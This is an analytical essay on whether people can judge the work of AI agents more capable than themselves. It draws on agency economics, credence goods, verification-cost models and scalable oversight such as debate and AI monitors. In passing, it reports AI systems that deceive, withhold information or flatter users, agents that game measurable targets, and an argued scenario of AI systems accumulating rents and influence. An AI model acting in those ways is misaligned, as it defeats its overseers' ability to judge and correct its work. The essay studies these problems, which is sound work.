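# Whether people can evaluate the work of AI agents more capable than themselves

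## What it takes to evaluate a more capable agent

People usually delegate tasks to someone who can do them better or faster, then rely on results they may be unable to judge. A patient, for example, can rarely judge a surgeon's work. The same problem now arises with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. When an agent is better at the work than the person who assigned it, that person may approve bad work or reject good work and never learn of the mistake. Researchers disagree about how much worse this problem gets as agents improve.

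For example, a manager at a retail company who is comfortable with spreadsheets but has never written a program might give an AI agent three jobs: to migrate the company's customer and order records from an old database to a new one, to forecast next year's demand for a product line, and to draft a legal strategy for a dispute with a supplier over late deliveries. A few hours later, the agent reports that the migration is complete and gives her a forty-page forecast and a memo that recommends settling. All of it looks professional, and she has to decide whether to accept it.

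In economic terms, the manager is the principal, the person or organisation that delegates a task and wants it done well, and the AI system is the agent, which carries it out. The economist Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided the problems between them into two types. In one, hidden action, the agent makes a choice that the principal cannot observe, typically how much effort to make. For example, the AI agent might skip the tedious comparison of old records with new ones and report only that the transfer finished. For the action to stay hidden, Arrow adds, the outcome must depend partly on something else. If careful work always succeeded and careless work always failed, the principal could infer the action from the result. But a migration might lose no orders because the agent was careful or because it was lucky.

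Under hidden information, the agent acts on something that the principal has not seen. The manager can read the whole legal memorandum, but if the agent based it on two thousand pages of contracts and emails that she has not read, she cannot tell whether those pages favour a settlement.

Neither type requires the agent to be more able than the principal. A landlord may know as much about farming as his tenant does and still be unable to watch him in the field. The capability gap is a separate quantity that measures how much better the agent is at the task than the principal who must evaluate the result. Arrow's example of the doctor involves both difficulties, because the patient comes to the doctor for knowledge he lacks and, lacking it, cannot check the doctor's diligence. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) describes a company that hires an outside engineer and lacks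 the knowledge to tell whether he complied with the safety standards.

A complete log of the AI agent's commands would therefore remove the hidden action but not the capability gap, because the manager cannot read database commands. It would also undo much of the benefit of delegating because, as *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) notes, a fully informed principal would have to process every tool call, document and reasoning trace herself.

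The current gap between agents' abilities and people's differs from task to task, so no single figure can express its size. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes agents that carry out longer sequences of action with less oversight but remain unreliable on complex tasks. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which addresses this unevenness, users may know a system's overall benchmark scores but not how reliable it is on the question in front of them. A manager who receives an excellent forecast from an agent therefore learns little about whether its legal memorandum is sound.

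### Three failures of evaluation

The most basic failure is that the principal cannot recognise good work when she sees it. This can happen even when she tries hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study with 36 participants, people oversaw an AI agent's code, ran tests and inspected the output. They never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they did produce. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks while their success at finding defects varied a good deal, so their confidence was no guide to when a task was beyond them.

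A principal may also recognise bad work too late. Suppose the company employs a database specialist who would find a fault in the migration within a day. If the agent switches the shops to the new database at midnight, new orders will have arrived there by the time the specialist finds the fault, and returning to the old database would lose them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and that an emergency stop works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it. Anyone can check the forecast against the actual sales, but only a year after the company has bought the stock.

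The volume of an agent's work can also make it hard to evaluate. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed people who reviewed an AI system's interactions after the fact. The system had 2,493 interactions over one lecture period, and the study concludes that no human could meaningfully have reviewed them all in real time. Reviewing them afterwards was more tolerable, though repetitive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same problem in legal terms, as agents whose speed and volume exceed the span of control of the person who answers for them. It finds the problem most acute where one or several people are responsible for many agents. Little seems to have been written about a remedy, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how to scale human review to large volumes of AI output.

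The remedy depends on why review fails. A competent reviewer with 2,493 items to check can read a random hundred and estimate how many of the rest are bad. Sampling does not help a reviewer who cannot recognise bad work, and neither does more time or more staff with the same limitation. When review comes too late, it needs a different remedy, such as a trial run on a copy of the data or a limit on what the agent may do before someone has checked its work. Even recognising bad work in time is not always enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a reviewer needs the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome, without which approval becomes largely a formality.

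### Checking the result and checking the process

The manager can inspect what the agent delivered or how it arrived at it. For the migration, checking the result is mostly enough. If every record in the old database has an identical copy in the new one, the agent's method hardly matters, although checking the records would not reveal whether the agent had left a copy of the customer list on an open server. The forecast can't be checked against next year's sales yet, so today she can only examine the data and the assumptions.

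Checking an agent's process is difficult at any level of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level mistake in carrying it out, while an operator who sees every tool call may miss the consequential one among hundreds. Better displays help only in part. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people verify an agent's steps. With the existing verbose display, participants missed small but important errors. A redesigned interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster, but it also, slightly worryingly, raised their confidence with no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

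An evaluator can err by accepting wrong work or by rejecting sound work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, finds that a number's presence in the source data is poor evidence that the paper attributes it correctly. A growth rate in the manager's forecast might be a real figure for the wrong region. If she checked only that the figure exists, she would approve work that is wrong, which is called false acceptance. The study also finds that most of the numbers a conservative checker could not verify were still traceable, so a manager who rejected everything she could not confirm would discard a lot of sound work.

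### Honest error and divergent aims

An agent's work may be bad because it made an honest mistake or because it pursued something other than what the principal wants. Classical agency theory mostly concerns the second case, such as an employee who would rather rest or an executive who wants a bigger office. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this source of trouble disappears with an artificial agent, which has no interests of its own, but that it is still difficult to write down an objective completely. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Kolt likewise thinks the problem with AI agents is often one of competence rather than motivation, but he notes that researchers have documented AI systems that deceive people, strategically withhold information or flatter them. He also points out that private companies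 build these agents, and that the agents do not by default owe the user undivided loyalty.

Good intentions would not be enough. LaCroix (2026) observes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that unequal information can lead an agent to act against the principal's wishes even when their incentives are identical. For example, an AI agent that wants exactly what the manager wants may still recommend a settlement the manager would not want, because nobody told it that the supplier is about to be sold.

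Evaluators have reason to distinguish honest errors from errors that come from a divergence of aims. Honest errors may turn up anywhere, so a sample of the work gives a fair picture of them. Errors that come from a divergence of aims tend to collect where nobody looks. This can happen without any planning by the agent, because training a system to satisfy a particular check removes the faults that the check detects and leaves the others.

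### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by whether and when a buyer can judge their quality, and this classification fits the manager's position rather well. In 1970, Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase (the style of a dress), from experience qualities, which she cannot. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a 2011 paper by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, gives wine as an example of an experience good, since the buyer learns what it is like by drinking it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them.

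Car repair is the standard example of work that a buyer struggles to evaluate, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains why. The customer does not know which repair the car needs. Afterwards he can see whether the car runs, but if it does, he can't tell whether he got the right repair or a larger one than he needed. He may not even know whether the mechanic did the work listed on the bill.

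The manager's three jobs span these classes. Parts of the migration are a search good, because someone can count and compare records before the shops switch over. The rest is an experience good, because she will find out if the monthly accounts fail to run. The forecast looks like an experience good with a year's delay, but she would need a long series of forecasts to judge the forecaster, because luck affects whether any single forecast turns out right. The legal strategy is close to a pure credence good, because if the company settles for a tolerable sum, the manager will never learn what would have happened in court. Sutter (2023) names legal advisers among the typical sellers of credence goods.

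Whether a good is a credence good, however, depends on who is buying it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself, such as a patient with medical training, may face no credence problem. Similarly, an experienced litigator could find faults in the memorandum that the manager would miss.

### The dispute

If the class depends on the buyer, it should also depend on the capability gap, and opinions differ on this point. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, frames the question neutrally. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets, and says automation could widen or narrow that gap.

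On a pessimistic reading, a widening capability gap turns ever more work into credence goods. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the fullest economic argument for a similar view. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but human time and slow feedback keep the cost of verifying the result high. The range of tasks agents can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to check. The paper sorts work by these two costs into four zones. Automation is safe where both costs are low, as perhaps with the migration. Where automation is cheap but verification is unaffordable, as perhaps with the legal strategy, the paper describes a "Runaway Risk Zone" in which firms have private reasons to deploy work that nobody has verified. The other two zones contain work that is still hard to automate, some of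 it checkable and some not.

They add that early commercial uses, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, mostly produced output that a person can check in seconds, so the good experience so far may be a poor guide to work that is harder to check. They also expect the number of competent checkers to shrink, because people gain expertise by doing the routine junior work that AI takes over.

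A better agent does not make any given job harder to check. For example, comparing two databases takes the same effort whoever did the migration. The gap causes harm if people respond to better agents by delegating longer and more consequential jobs, which Catalini and colleagues expect, or if the errors that remain are the ones that look right. Their conclusion also assumes that the cost of verification stays tied to human time, which both replies dispute.

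The first reply is that checking is often much easier than doing. A solved sudoku takes a minute to check however long it took to solve, and computer scientists have a substantial theory of when this holds. Where it does, the capability gap matters little. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) extends the idea to software that no reviewer could follow change by change. People would judge the short, stable decisions and contracts that each change must satisfy, and machines would do the rest. The paper presents this as opinion, and it works only as far as people can write down what they want in a form that can be checked. The manager can do that for her records, but it is hard to see how she would do it for "a good legal strategy". The reply helps least with tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify, which is where human oversight scales worst, according to a finding by Zhu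 and colleagues cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

The second reply is that AI can assist the reviewer. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tests a simpler arrangement, where a second AI model reads the user's conversation with a possibly untrustworthy one and privately advises the user. The manager might likewise ask another system to criticize the legal memorandum, and she could be able to judge a good objection even though she can't judge the memorandum as a whole.

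Catalini and colleagues think this shortcut breeds false confidence because AI systems share blind spots and so tend to be wrong on the same items, a problem usually called correlated errors. Kolt calls AI monitors promising but potentially perilous, because they are open to the same risks as the agents they watch and people may rely on those agents more when a monitor is there. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether the existing proposals work for fuzzy research tasks, which have no clear right answer, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank the main methods for agents in production. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the field has made progress in limited settings, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

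## Economic models of hidden action and of the cost of checking

Economists usually study hidden action by asking what it costs to give an agent enough incentive to work carefully. In a simple model, the agent can work carefully, at a cost to itself of c = 10 in time, effort or computing power, or carelessly, at no cost. The principal cannot see which it chose, so she relies on an evaluator who examines the finished work and passes or rejects it. The evaluator passes careful work with probability 0.9 and careless work with probability p, the rate of false acceptance.

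The principal pays a bonus b if the work passes and nothing if it fails. She cannot fine the agent, a restriction that economists call limited liability. An agent that works carefully can expect to gain 0.9b − c, and one that cuts corners can expect pb. The agent therefore takes care only if

0.9b − c ≥ pb, which means b ≥ c/(0.9 − p).

The principal has no reason to pay more than this minimum. At b = c/(0.9 − p), a careful agent's expected gain after covering its own cost is

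0.9b − c = 0.9c/(0.9 − p) − c = pc/(0.9 − p).

This is the agency rent, the amount the agent gains at the principal's expense because she cannot see what it does. It equals pb, the average amount a careless agent would collect when the evaluator fails to catch it. To get careful work, the principal has to leave a careful agent at least as well off.

| False acceptance rate p | Smallest bonus that works | Agency rent |
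|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 16.7 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 33.3 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.9 | none | – |

The rent rises slowly at first and then very fast. At p = 0.9 the evaluator passes both kinds of work equally often, so any bonus rewards both equally and the agent gains nothing by spending the 10.

The principal may also give up on careful work whose value exceeds its cost. Suppose careful work is worth 50 more to her than careless work and costs the agent only 10. Her expected payment for careful work is 9/(0.9 − p), which exceeds 50 once p passes 0.72. Beyond that point she does better to offer no bonus and settle for careless work, even though the evaluator still rejects more than a quarter of it at that threshold.

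In textbook versions of the model, the uncertainty lies in the outcome of the work rather than in its evaluation. In an example from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a miner's hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds, and the employer can tell perfectly well whether there is gold. With an effort cost of 10, the same algebra gives a bonus of 30 (the paper prints 100, apparently a slip). The noise in this example comes from the geology, which the employer cannot improve. When it comes from the evaluator instead, a better evaluator lowers the rent.

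The capability gap can enter the model here, but the algebra does not imply that p rises with the agent's ability. p might rise if a more fluent agent's careless work looks more finished. But a more able agent may also find careful work easier, which would lower c, and the rent is proportional to c. When p goes from 0.3 to 0.6, the rent goes from half of c to twice c, so c would have to fall to a quarter of its original value to keep the rent the same. Whether better agents meet that condition is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a database migration and a legal memorandum.

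### What takes the place of pay

For AI systems, training scores and customers' choices work somewhat like wages. During training, people or programs score the system's output, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After release, customers keep using an agent or drop it, which affects how much its seller earns. Both the scores and the customers' choices depend on an evaluator's verdict, so the false acceptance rate matters in both cases.

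Training differs from pay, however, because a score costs the developer nothing and can be negative. Limited liability therefore no longer holds, and without it the rent disappears. At p = 0.8, for example, a principal who could impose fines might pay 20 for a pass and charge 80 for a failure. Careful and careless work would then both leave the agent with zero on average, and a slightly wider spread between the two outcomes would make careful work the better choice. The rent column of the table therefore has no literal counterpart in training.

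The last row does have one. If careful and careless work pass equally often, the system can't learn care from the scores. If careless work passes more often, perhaps because it sounds more confident, training pushes the system towards it. This is worse than the economic case, where a principal whose evaluator can't tell careful from careless work can at least decline to pay the bonus. If careful work passes more often, the system can learn care, but a weaker evaluator means that training needs more scored examples. Telling the two pass rates apart with a given statistical confidence takes about thirty times as many at p = 0.8 as at p = 0.3.

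Selection by customers is closer to ordinary economics, because the agent comes from a company that can save money by cutting costs. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a seller who secretly chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to use on each task (a token is a chunk of text and the usual unit of billing). A seller paid per token gains by making the model produce needlessly long output or by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson propose that the customer instead pay a share of the output's value.

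In their model, quality rises with the number of tokens but levels off at a ceiling. The customer's best offer is the square root of the smallest share at which the seller would do any work. If the seller would start at 4 percent, the customer should offer 20 percent and would get 80 percent of the maximum quality. If the seller can choose between two language models, he may switch from the cheaper one to the better one at a certain share, so a slightly higher offer can raise quality sharply. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to six pairs of openly available language models, using mathematics problems and questions from many academic disciplines. Simple learning programs acting as customer and seller settled close to the predicted contracts.

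In this model, though, the customer can observe the quality of what she gets, and both sets of test questions come with answer keys. The seller's effort is hidden, but there is no capability gap. The manager could not pay for the legal memorandum this way, because there would be no agreed quality figure to pay a share of.

The analogy with pay weakens further because the two-effort model describes an agent that can do careful work and chooses whether to. If an AI agent misreads a contract because it cannot do any better, a bonus won't help. The model also assumes that the principal knows what the agent could do and how burdensome it would find each option. Developers often don't know either of these things about a system they have trained.

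### Rewarding what can be measured

The models so far treat work as either all good or all bad. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled jobs with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure. They showed that if the parts compete for the agent's effort, a stronger reward for the measured parts draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between moving a manager's records, which she can count, and securing the new database, which she cannot judge. Each task is worthless to her without the other, so let the value of the job be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split gives a value of 25. If she pays by the record and the agent spends nine hours on the records and one on security, the value falls to 9, even though the number of records moved, the only result she can measure, rises by 80 percent. She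 would do better to pay a flat fee, provided the agent has no strong reason of its own to neglect either task.

In the two-effort model a more accurate evaluator always helps the principal, but here the effect depends on how she uses the accuracy. If she gets better at measuring one part of the job and responds by rewarding that part more heavily, she can end up worse off than when she could measure neither part.

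Catalini and colleagues apply this result to AI agents and cite evidence that organisations behave in the same way. Courty and Marschke documented the gaming of performance measures in 2004, and a 2025 study by Wu found that firms without strong internal alignment mostly focused on meeting the specific requirements of a test, such as one using a crash-test dummy, and neglected the wider purpose of the regulation. Neither study involves AI agents. There is some reason to expect a stronger effect with them, because an employer's budget limits the size of a bonus, while a developer can train an agent against an automatic test for as long as computers are available.

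### Whether rents grow with the gap

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, publicly debated whether smarter agents extract larger rents. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some of them come to seek influence. Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this looked like an ordinary agency problem with an extraordinary outcome. He found it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so that if people do twice as much through agents and get twice the value, they lose about twice as much to agency failures and still come out ahead. On his reading, Christiano's argument required losses to grow so much faster than gains that people would end up "apocalypse level worse off", and Hanson saw no support for that in the economic literature.

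In the two-effort model, Hanson's proportional growth occurs when the stakes and the cost c both double and p stays the same. The pessimistic reading holds only if p rises as agents improve. Neither man gave a measurement of p.

Hanson also gave an example, which Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes and disputes. A rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson thinks it far from obvious that smarter agents would leave the child worse off on average. The model partly supports him. Suppose only careful work has any value. A principal with p = 0.3 pays 15 on average for a job worth 100 and keeps 85. If she hires an abler agent whose work she judges much less well, with p = 0.8, she pays 90 on average. She is still better off if that agent's work is worth more than 175, although the agent's rent is sixteen times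 as large.

Armstrong replied that the economic literature assumes institutions that can enforce contracts and punish betrayal, and that these institutions might not hold against very capable AI systems. Advisers have deposed rulers throughout history, but economic models of agency rarely if ever count this as a loss. The discussion of Armstrong's post included a test of whether a wider gap in ability between principal and agent makes things worse. If advisers depose child monarchs no more often than adult ones, that is some evidence that it does not. It would be weak evidence about AI, because the test varies the ruler's ability while the adviser's stays at about the usual human level.

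Christiano thought ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario if AI systems accumulated them and later used them to gain influence over the future. The serious loss would then come after the delegated task was over. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can extract but reveal little about what it does with the proceeds. Hanson and Christiano agreed that owners could take most of the wealth that AI systems generate, leaving the systems only the rents.

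In 2020, Carlier and Davidson surveyed the principal-agent literature for what it implied about this dispute. After searching extensively and talking with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is more boundedly rational (less able to foresee and calculate) than the agent. Economists have had little reason to write such papers. When they study mistakes in contracts, an individual customer or employee usually makes the mistakes, and the cleverer party is the firm that wrote the contract.

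They concluded that the literature is consistent with AI agents earning rents but shows very little about how large those rents would be. The results depend heavily on the details of each model, and in most models the principal knows every action open to the agent. In one exception, an employer is unaware that a worker can inflate short-term results by worsening later ones. The worker does so and the employer is worse off, which is predictable from the set-up.

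Hanson disagreed, replying that some models with limited principals and fully rational agents do exist and don't show huge added rents. He added that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. With only two papers, the literature seems too thin to show whether a large gap is harmless or dangerous. The count is also six years old, and Carlier and Davidson didn't describe their search method well enough for someone to repeat it.

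They did give one reason for optimism. AI agents may face stiffer competition than people do, and so earn smaller rents, because anyone with the hardware can copy and run an AI system, while training another human specialist takes years. Harder tasks and harder monitoring would increase those rents.

In the two-effort model, competition between agents does not lower the bonus, because the principal knows that an agent offered less than c/(0.9 − p) will cut corners. Limited liability also prevents agents from paying to be hired. A company selling AI agents, however, has money of its own and can promise a refund or compensation if the work turns out badly. Catalini and colleagues expect a market of this kind, in which vendors sell insured outcomes. A guarantee brings back the fine and so reduces the rent. But it only works if somebody can eventually establish that the work was bad, so the buyer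 of a credence good may never be able to make a claim.

### What checking costs

These models take the evaluator's accuracy as given. Catalini and colleagues ask which work people can afford to check at all, and they put a formula on each of the two costs that they compare. In the simpler version of their model, the cost of automating a task is i/K, where i ranks tasks from the easiest to automate (0) to the hardest (1) and K stands for computing power together with accumulated knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

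w(S) · t/S,

where S is the checker's stock of experience, w(S) is the wage that such experience commands, and t is the time it takes for the truth about the result to emerge.

Suppose a checker has experience S = 10 and earns a wage of 100 an hour. If an error shows up after one hour, as when a program fails to run, verification costs 100 × 1/10 = 10. If it takes 1,000 hours to show up, verification costs 10,000. The model also has a verification budget B, the most that anyone will pay to have a task checked. With B = 500, only the quick task is checked. At the same wage, the checker's experience would have to rise above 200 to bring the slow task within the budget.

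But the wage is unlikely to stay the same. If pay grows faster than experience, more experienced checkers can cost more per check even though they are quicker. Suppose the wage is S squared. The checker with S = 10 still earns 100, but one with S = 20 earns 400 and charges 20 for the quick check instead of 10.

An agent replaces a person on a task when automation costs less than the wage, and the work is checked when checking costs less than B. These two thresholds define the paper's four zones.

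| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The measurability gap is the fraction that agents can do cheaply minus the fraction that people can afford to verify. The gap can be misleading because it is a difference between totals and doesn't depend on which tasks are in them. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents can do 60 cheaply and people can afford to verify 60, but only 30 are on both lists. The gap is then zero, even though 30 tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the danger comes from the unverified tasks themselves. They keep the gap as a rough gauge for a world where agents can do almost everything, since it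 is then close to the fraction of tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone.

In the model, the expected loss of competent checkers would also widen the gap. People build up experience by working and by deliberate practice, and lose it at a steady rate d, so their experience S settles at the time they spend on both activities divided by d. If automation halves the time spent working and no practice replaces it, S halves and every check costs twice as much at the same wage. Checking may also speed up automation, because an expert's corrections are good training data for the next system.

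A company has its own reasons to check too little, because it bears only part of the harm from a bad result and gets only part of the benefit when its checking methods help others. Possible remedies under the model include stricter liability, which would raise B; simulated practice, which would raise S; and better monitoring tools, which would shorten t.

### How far the verification model reaches

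The verification formula has no term for how much more capable the agent is than the person checking it, so the model leaves open whether an abler agent's mistakes are harder to see. In the formula, a mediocre agent's work costs the same to verify as a brilliant one's. Catalini and colleagues intend something like this, since they argue that the limit is the checker's time, not her understanding. They point out that a person who can judge one agent's output still cannot judge the output of a hundred agents running at once. But this argument leaves out the manager who cannot judge even one legal memorandum. The formula also has no term for the number of agents, so the verifiable share it gives is the same whether a company runs ten agents or ten thousand.

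The formula also treats waiting time oddly. After a year, or 8,760 hours, actual sales will show how good the manager's demand forecast was. With the same wage and experience as before, the formula puts the cost of verifying the forecast at 87,600, although comparing it with a sales report takes perhaps an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues defend this by counting the whole period in which an error could go unnoticed as a "duration of liability". That liability is a real cost, but its size depends on what the error would do, and the formula gives 87,600 whether the forecast governs one shelf of umbrellas or the whole company. The formula also divides the waiting time by the checker's experience. Experience can sometimes help a checker foresee an outcome, but it doesn't shorten the wait for actual sales.

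One could instead add the labour cost of checking to the expected damage from an undetected error. Suppose a check takes four hours at a wage of 100, and an undetected error costs the company 50 an hour for 1,000 hours. The total is 400 + 5,000 if the agent errs in one case out of ten, and 400 + 500 if it errs in one out of a hundred. By this measure, a more reliable agent makes slow feedback much less expensive, which is roughly the opposite of the pessimistic conclusion. That conclusion holds again if people respond by giving the better agent work in which an error costs ten times as much.

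No one has fitted the model to data either. The wage, the budget and the growth of computing power are all assumptions, and experience has no unit, so a real auditor can't be assigned a value for it. The paper considers AI checkers, whose cost would fall as computing power grows, but its large penalty for their correlated errors is also an assumption. The model is therefore useful for sorting tasks and seeing what could shift them between zones, but not for estimating how much work is in the Runaway Risk Zone today or how fast the zone is growing.

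### Whether human effort grows with the amount of work

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models how human effort depends on the volume of work, which the verification formula leaves out. It treats a task as a series of decisions. For a fixed fraction of them, the agent cannot guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person must also check the output, correct mistakes and divide the job into pieces, all of which take time in proportion to the number of decisions. Total human effort is therefore proportional to the size of the task. A better agent reduces the average effort per decision, but a task twice the size still takes twice the effort.

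His clearest example is an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time. It completes a hundred steps without error in only 36.6 percent of attempts. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch between checks above 80 percent, a person has to check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a job of 1,000 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, she needs only four or five checks, but a job ten times as long would again require about 45.

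In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent that could correct some of its own mistakes reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units. If a company then gave its agents about 2.3 times as much work, total human effort would return to its earlier level. The simulations can't confirm the theory, though, because they run on the same assumptions, and Liang says the proportional growth is essentially bookkeeping. He adds that the assumption about checking would not hold with automatic tests or formal proofs. It also doesn't hold for random sampling, since the sample needed to estimate an error rate hardly grows with the number of records. The manager has to check a fixed fraction only if she needs to find the individual errors and has no program that can find them.

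### Delegating without checking

All of this assumes that anyone able to check will do so. In practice the checker is often an employee with her own interests, and Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model such an employee's choices in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker decides what share of her tasks to hand to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the results. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Her employer sees only whether tasks succeed, and has more at stake than she does.

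The main result is that small differences between workers can produce large differences in behaviour, because a worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates. If delegating one more task makes her better off, delegating all of them does too.

In the paper's own illustration, the worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI system at 65 percent. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so letting the system do a task unchecked lowers her average payoff by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 but saves her the effort of doing it. If she is poor at spotting the system's errors, a small difference in effort changes her behavior completely. She does all her work by hand when the effort per task is equivalent to a loss of 1.39, but at 1.41 she hands over everything and checks nothing, and her success rate falls by ten percentage points. The employer, for whom the difference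 between success and failure is 26, then loses 2.6 per task and gets back only about 0.4 from her reduced effort.

Now suppose the AI system improves from 65 to 70 percent. The worker loses only 0.7 by delegating without checking, so everyone whose effort cost lies between 0.7 and 1.4 stops working by hand. Their success rate drops from 75 to 70 percent because the system got better. This drop is perhaps the most direct support for the pessimistic reading in any of these models. However, it does not require the system to be more capable than the worker, and in this example the system is less capable. Once the system passes 75 percent, even unchecked delegation raises the success rate.

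Skill at checking can have a similar effect. A worker with an effort cost of 1 does everything by hand until her checking skill reaches about 0.35 on the paper's scale. She then delegates everything and catches about 35 percent of the system's errors. Her success rate is then 74 percent, slightly lower than when she worked alone. Above that skill level, she and her employer are both better off.

The jumps occur mainly when workers move from doing the task to delegating it. Under these formulas, the change from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother, because checking effort starts at zero and grows with skill, but it can also jump if the first few minutes of checking catch almost nothing. The jump into delegation depends on the straight-line payoff. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and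 the change becomes gradual. A real office would presumably look more like that, although under the model the workers who are worst at checking would still check less.

Huang and colleagues also show how one might fit the model to records of actual work, using diagnostic readings by 33 clinicians with and without an AI system. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7 percent of 38 cases. With the system's help, the clinician did so in 39.5 percent of cases and took about two thirds of the time. The system alone managed 36.8 percent. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught 9.3 percent of the system's errors. But the estimate depends on a difference of one case, because the clinician with help matched the experts in 15 cases and the system alone in 14. They offer it as a demonstration of the method, not as a test of the theory.

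An employer might respond by leaving more of the decision to people. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues in which workers stop gathering information when an AI system usually has the final say, so a firm may do better to leave a person in charge even when the system predicts more accurately. The employer could also pay workers to check. In Huang and colleagues' model, this leads more workers to check what they delegate, but the employer must be able to see how much checking they do. If she can't, the checking is itself a hidden action. She could plant known errors in the AI system's output and pay reviewers for each one they find. Holmström and Milgrom's result would then apply to the reviewers, who would have good reason to look for the kind of error the employer plants.

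## When checking is easier than doing

The economic models take the difficulty of checking as given, but it depends partly on the kind of task. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a search. Someone who tries dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn fails 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

The two factors are a certificate, extra information that comes with an answer and lets a weaker party check it quickly. Checking becomes easier relative to factoring as the number grows. Nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two random 300-digit primes, but a laptop can multiply the two primes in a fraction of a second. The person checking does not need to know how the agent found the factors, so it hardly matters that the agent is more capable.

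Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, though nobody has proved it.

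Under the definition, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have short certificates. Suppose the manager asks an agent whether a van can visit all 20 of the company's shops in a round trip of less than 600 kilometres. If it can, the agent shows her the route and she adds up the distances. If it can't, the agent has no obvious thing to show her, because it would have to rule out all of the roughly 60 quadrillion possible round trips. Some "no" answers have short certificates too. For example, if the parcels weigh 11 tonnes and the vans hold 10, a single sum proves that the parcels won't fit. But most researchers expect that many "no" answers have none.

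The claim that a plan is the best one presents the same difficulty, because it means that the plan works and that no better one exists. A principal often wants assurance that something doesn't exist, such as a security hole in the new database or a stronger legal argument for the company than the one in the memorandum.

### Letting an opponent point to the mistake

An opponent can make some of these claims checkable. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate before a human judge. If one debater, Alice, claims that her route is the shortest, the other, Bob, can refute her by producing a shorter one, and the judge only has to compare the two lengths. If Bob is good at finding routes and gains by winning, his failure to produce a shorter one is evidence that none exists, although the judge is then relying on Bob's ability.

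A judge may need to hear more than one reply before deciding. In an example from the paper, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. If the judge had stopped the debate as soon as she felt able to decide, she might have chosen wrongly, so it continues until one side has nothing to add that could change her mind.

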